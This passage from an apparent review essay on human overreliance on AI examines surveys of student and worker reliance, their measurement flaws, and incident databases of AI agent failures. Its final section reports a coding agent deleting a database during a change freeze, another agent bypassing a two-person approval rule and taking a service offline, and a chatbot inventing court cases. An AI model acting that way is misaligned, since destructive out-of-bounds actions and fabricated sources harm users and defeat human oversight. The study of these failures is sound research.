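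The best survey evidence for the ignorance account comes from Hossain (2026), in *Four Types of LLM Reliance and Their Predictors Among Undergraduate Writers*. Hossain asked 382 undergraduates at a public university in the United States how they used AI for academic writing, and sorted them by the kind of use they endorsed most strongly:

- Strategic users (34.3%) use AI deliberately and check what it produces.
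- Instrumental users (30.9%) give it limited jobs, such as rephrasing a sentence.
- Dialogic users (30.4%) develop text with it over several rounds.
- Dependent users (4.5%) put its suggestions into their drafts with little revision.

Hossain then tested which factors predicted a student's type and overall level of reliance on AI. In the table, an odds ratio below 1 means that each additional point on a seven-point scale was associated with lower odds of being Dependent rather than Strategic.

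| Predictor | Odds ratio, Dependent rather than Strategic | Coefficient for intensity of reliance |
|---|---|---|
| Self-rated AI literacy | 0.11 | −0.03 |
| Past exposure to AI | 6.83 | 0.31 |
| Expected success and value of using AI | 2.07 | 0.63 |

Hossain's literacy score combines questions about knowledge with the questions about exposure, so the contrast between literacy and exposure is smaller than it looks. The score appears to be the average of the two. If so, the published odds ratios imply that each extra point of knowledge cut the odds of being Dependent by about two-thirds, and each extra point of exposure slightly more than doubled them. Knowledge and experience still have opposite associations with dependence, which may be why experience made no difference in the survey by Choudhuri and colleagues.

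However, there were only 17 Dependent users, so the estimates are very uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval for literacy of 0.03 to 0.37. The questions also overlap. One literacy statement was about being able to detect errors in AI content, and one Strategic use statement was about verifying facts in AI text. A student who agrees with the first will probably agree with the second, whatever she does in practice.

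All 14 students Hossain interviewed had come across citations that AI had made up, and they had mostly learned to verify its answers by trial and error, not through formal teaching. One student, Tyler, described going back to the textbook and "trying to disprove it almost". The interviews support the claim that many people never learn a checking procedure from anyone else, but they also show that some students can work one out themselves after AI has misled them.

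### Impulsive users

Jiang and Wang (2026), in *Addicted to AI?*, compared six possible causes of dependency among 565 trainee teachers in China. They defined dependency as turning to AI by default, struggling to work without it and accepting its answers without checking them. About 54% of the trainees said their first reaction to a task was to ask AI, 44% gave it even tasks they could do themselves, and 31% said they couldn't be bothered to check its conclusions.

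| Predictor of dependency | Simple correlation | Coefficient in the full model |
|---|---|---|
| Impulsivity | 0.58 | 0.40 |
| Attachment to AI as a companion | 0.45 | 0.28 |
| Anxiety about AI and missing out | 0.49 | 0.15 |
| Self-rated AI literacy | −0.14 | −0.19 |
| Trust in AI's accuracy | 0.41 | 0.11 (not reliable) |
| AI use among peers | 0.13 | 0.08 (not reliable) |

Literacy reduced dependency somewhat, but by less than half as much as impulsivity increased it. Its simple correlation with dependency understates this protection, because trainees who rated themselves as more literate also trusted AI more and had more peers who used it. Nearly everyone claimed high literacy (the average was 5.76 out of 7), which made an effect hard to detect. Jiang and Wang also relied on trainees' own ratings of their literacy, and people who don't know how AI fails may be unaware of that gap in their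 knowledge.

Impulsivity is hard to assign to one account of overreliance. Jiang and Wang describe it as a preference for immediate reward over effort that pays off later. One student they interviewed said that writing something took over an hour alone and five minutes with AI, which sounds like a simple comparison of time. But an impulsive person may also intend to check an answer and then fail to resist sending it unchecked, which is a failure of control. Neither case requires poor monitoring, so although impulsivity was the strongest predictor in this survey, that result is not evidence that people misjudge their own thinking.

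Many trainees were aware of the problem. About 47% wanted to reduce their dependence, and 44% worried that it would damage their teaching. Like Goetze's sister, one first-year student saw the problem but carried on. The student reported writing whatever was possible without AI "or my mind atrophies", yet still offloading heavily and feeling guilty about it. A rule about when to start alone might help more than further warnings about the risks. Jiang and Wang recommend training of this kind, but they did not test it.

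### What people want from AI

In Hossain's survey, the benefits students expected from AI best predicted how intensely they relied on it, with a coefficient of 0.63. Hossain concludes that motivation determines how much students rely on AI and literacy determines how they do so. But expected benefits also predicted how students relied on AI, since each extra point doubled the odds of being Dependent instead of Strategic. The intensity score also averaged all 20 statements about reliance, including eight that described strategic use, so checking facts could raise a student's score.

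Also unsurprisingly, students who expect AI to improve their work use it more. The motivational account makes a different claim, that people don't care enough about errors to look for them, but students can expect a lot from AI and still want every citation to be right.

Unlike most of the other researchers, Suh, Hadley and Saha (2026) followed people over time in *Early Signals of Problematic AI Use*. They surveyed 114 US adults in August 2024 about four motives for using AI, and a year later about problematic use, which people find hard to regulate and which interferes with their lives. Each motive predicted later problematic use, with coefficients of 0.33 for social contact, 0.31 for escape from problems, 0.29 for entertainment and 0.20 for practical help. When Suh and colleagues put all four motives in one model, they could no longer separate their effects, so the overall strength of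 people's motivation may have mattered more than its type.

Emotional use accounted for much of the association. People with stronger motives in 2024 were more likely in 2025 to use AI to manage their feelings or get through difficulties, and those who did so reported more problematic use. How often people used AI accounted for less. But Suh and colleagues measured emotional use and problematic use at the same time, so they can't show which came first. They also didn't measure problematic use in 2024, so some people may already have had the problem when they reported their motives.

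Problematic use also differs from overreliance, since a person can struggle to stop talking to a chatbot late at night and still check everything it tells her about a contract. Only seven of the 114 participants scored above the midpoint on the scale. Motivation in this study also means wanting to use AI, and Suh and colleagues define the outcome partly as difficulty regulating use. Their result therefore fits a failure of control arising from strong motives as well as it fits a lack of motivation to check.

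Impulsivity had almost no correlation with problematic use in this study (0.06), but it was strongly linked to dependency among the trainee teachers. The results may differ because the two studies measured different outcomes. Dropout may also have contributed, because the 35 people who did not return for the second survey were more impulsive than those who did, which would make any link harder to detect.

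People's confidence in AI may matter as well as what they want from it. In 2025, Lee and colleagues surveyed 319 knowledge workers, people who mainly handle information in their jobs. According to EDUCAUSE Review's *The Paradox of AI Assistance* (2025), those who trusted AI more tended to believe that it reduced the effort of thinking critically. Choudhuri and colleagues describe the same survey as finding less critical thinking among workers with more confidence in AI. This could be overreliance or sensible deference to a reliable tool. Researchers would need to know how often the AI was right on each person's tasks to tell which.

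### Ethical attitudes and responsible use

León Luyo, Marquez-Yauri and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Literacy and the Responsible Use of Generative AI*, surveyed 820 undergraduates in Peru, where universities have few rules on AI. They counted use as responsible if students followed academic rules, verified what AI produced and disclosed its contribution. Students with higher AI literacy reported more self-regulated learning (coefficient 0.63), and those with more self-regulated learning reported more responsible use (0.45). The indirect link between literacy and responsible use, through self-regulated learning, was 0.28 and the direct link was 0.24, so self-regulated learning accounted for 53.4% of the total link.

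The figures fit the idea that people need self-regulation to turn knowledge into behaviour. But León Luyo and colleagues collected all the answers at one time, so the figures also fit the idea that students learn to regulate their work by using AI responsibly.

Technostress is the strain people feel when technology demands more than they can manage. Among students with more technostress, the link between self-regulated learning and responsible use was weaker, but the link between literacy and self-regulated learning was not. As a result, the indirect link between literacy and responsible use fell from 0.34 at low technostress to 0.11 at high technostress. Stressed students may still have good study habits but fail to apply them when using AI, like Ben on his busy afternoon.

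This survey is only a limited test of the ethical account, because responsible use was the outcome rather than the explanation. León Luyo and colleagues also include judging the ethics of using AI in their definition of AI literacy, which makes it hard to separate knowing how AI fails from caring about using it properly.

Ethical beliefs can affect whether students use AI at all. In Hossain's study, 47 of the 361 students who answered an open-ended question (13%) said they refused to use it because of personal ethical commitments. These students can't over-rely on AI while they avoid it, but their refusal does not show that ethical concern makes users more careful. Among students who did use AI, 11 of the 14 interviewed called their instructor's policy the main influence on their decisions about AI in each course. A policy that permits AI may settle students' doubts about cheating, but they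 may still not know how to verify an answer.

### Asking people what they fail to notice

Monitoring is hard to measure by questionnaire, because people who monitor badly may not know it. Of the three people who missed the renewal clause, Ben might agree with Guo and Dong's statement about evaluating feedback before accepting it, because he thinks of himself as someone who checks. Carla would certainly agree, since she rereads every summary, even though that check can't work. Only Ana, who has never thought about checking summaries, might disagree. Ben and Carla would then count as good monitors despite missing the clause.

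How much people's misreporting of their own checking distorts a survey's results depends on how researchers measure overreliance. Suppose 50 of 100 students check AI's answers and accept 20% of the wrong ones, while the other 50 don't check and accept 80%. Half of those who don't check believe they do, so 75 students say they check. If researchers gave everyone a test with planted errors, these 75 would accept 40% of the wrong answers on average, compared with 80% for the 25 who admit to not checking. The measured difference would be 40 percentage points, although the true difference is 60.

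If the researchers instead asked students how often they accept wrong answers, the 25 who are mistaken about themselves would probably say they rarely do. The survey would then show a clear 60-point difference between careful and careless students, but it would misclassify a quarter of the students as careful. The regulation account is mainly about these students.

Overlapping questions can also create a link between a trait and overreliance. Guo and Dong's statements about evaluating feedback are nearly the opposite of their statements about accepting it without careful checking. The definition of overreliance can cause the same problem. *Academic AI overreliance scale* (Oleas, Rodas and Alarcón Rubio, 2026) presents a questionnaire developed with two samples of 437 health sciences students in Ecuador. It defines overreliance as a persistent tendency to hand over intellectual work and self-regulation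 to AI, for example by having it monitor one's progress or judge whether one's work is good enough. The paper distinguishes this from poor self-regulation in general, which can occur without AI. Even so, researchers who used this scale to test whether poor self-regulation leads to overreliance would probably find a link, because both measures ask about self-regulation.

Other questions assume a motive for the behavior they measure. Jiang and Wang asked trainees whether they agreed that they couldn't be bothered to verify AI's conclusions. Someone who never verifies an answer because it always feels right would have to disagree, so the survey would not record her failure to check. Reported difficulty working without AI might reflect low confidence, lack of practice or a heavy workload.

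Differences in wording and scoring also make it hard to say how common overreliance is. The average student in Ningbo nearly agreed that she usually accepts AI feedback without careful checking. Among the trainee teachers, 31% couldn't be bothered to verify AI's conclusions, while only 4.5% of Hossain's students were classified as Dependent. The populations differ, and Hossain also assigned each student to a single type. A student who scored 5 out of 7 for dependent use and 6 for instrumental use would count as Instrumental, so the 4.5% leaves out some students who often accept AI's suggestions with little revision.

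### Failures with AI agents

Incident reports can record lapses that users don't notice in themselves. In *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) studied failures involving AI agents, which carry out tasks for users with some independence. From 3,754 records in two public databases of AI incidents, they selected 695 in which something went wrong between an agent and the people who used or encountered it. They sorted these into 12 kinds of failure and noted how much the agent did by itself. All 12 kinds occurred both when users took part in each step and when the agent took the lead.

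In some of the incidents where agents had more independence, people stopped supervising a system while it was still performing as expected. They may have drifted into this without noticing, as Lopez-Lopez and colleagues describe, or they may have decided that the system's record justified less supervision. The databases draw on news reports, which seldom reveal what a supervisor was thinking.

An agent may do harm before its user has a chance to doubt its answer. In July 2025, a coding agent made by the company Replit deleted a company founder's database during a period when he had forbidden changes, and he found out only afterwards. Checking the agent's report carefully would have come too late, so a useful rule would have had to apply earlier, for example by prompting him to limit the agent's access or make a separate backup before giving it the task. In another case, an Amazon agent called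 Kiro was fixing a bug when it took a service offline in mainland China for about thirteen hours. Two people were supposed to approve changes, but the agent had enough access to bypass that rule.

Approving every step is not a complete solution either. Wang and colleagues cite earlier research in which people assigned to check automated recommendations came to accept them without proper scrutiny. They argue that users need options between approving everything and handing over the whole task. If an agent stopped for approval only before deleting files or spending money, the user would have fewer approvals to consider and a clearer reason to take each one seriously.

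The 695 incidents can't show how often people over-rely on agents, because many involve other problems, such as a chatbot that declared its love for a journalist, and the databases contain only cases that became public. Wang and colleagues also checked a random sample of 280 records that their search had not selected and found 23 that belonged in the study, which suggests that the search missed about 230 in all.

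Wang and colleagues' collection also leaves out errors that somebody caught in time, because they excluded incidents in which an agent caused no actual failure or harm. This gap matters more for judging procedures. Kate Hurley, the student who wrote the EDUCAUSE Review article, describes such an error with a chatbot. A friend of hers used ChatGPT to find court cases for a law review article, and it made them up. The friend did not notice, but an editor found the mistakes when double-checking the sources before publication.
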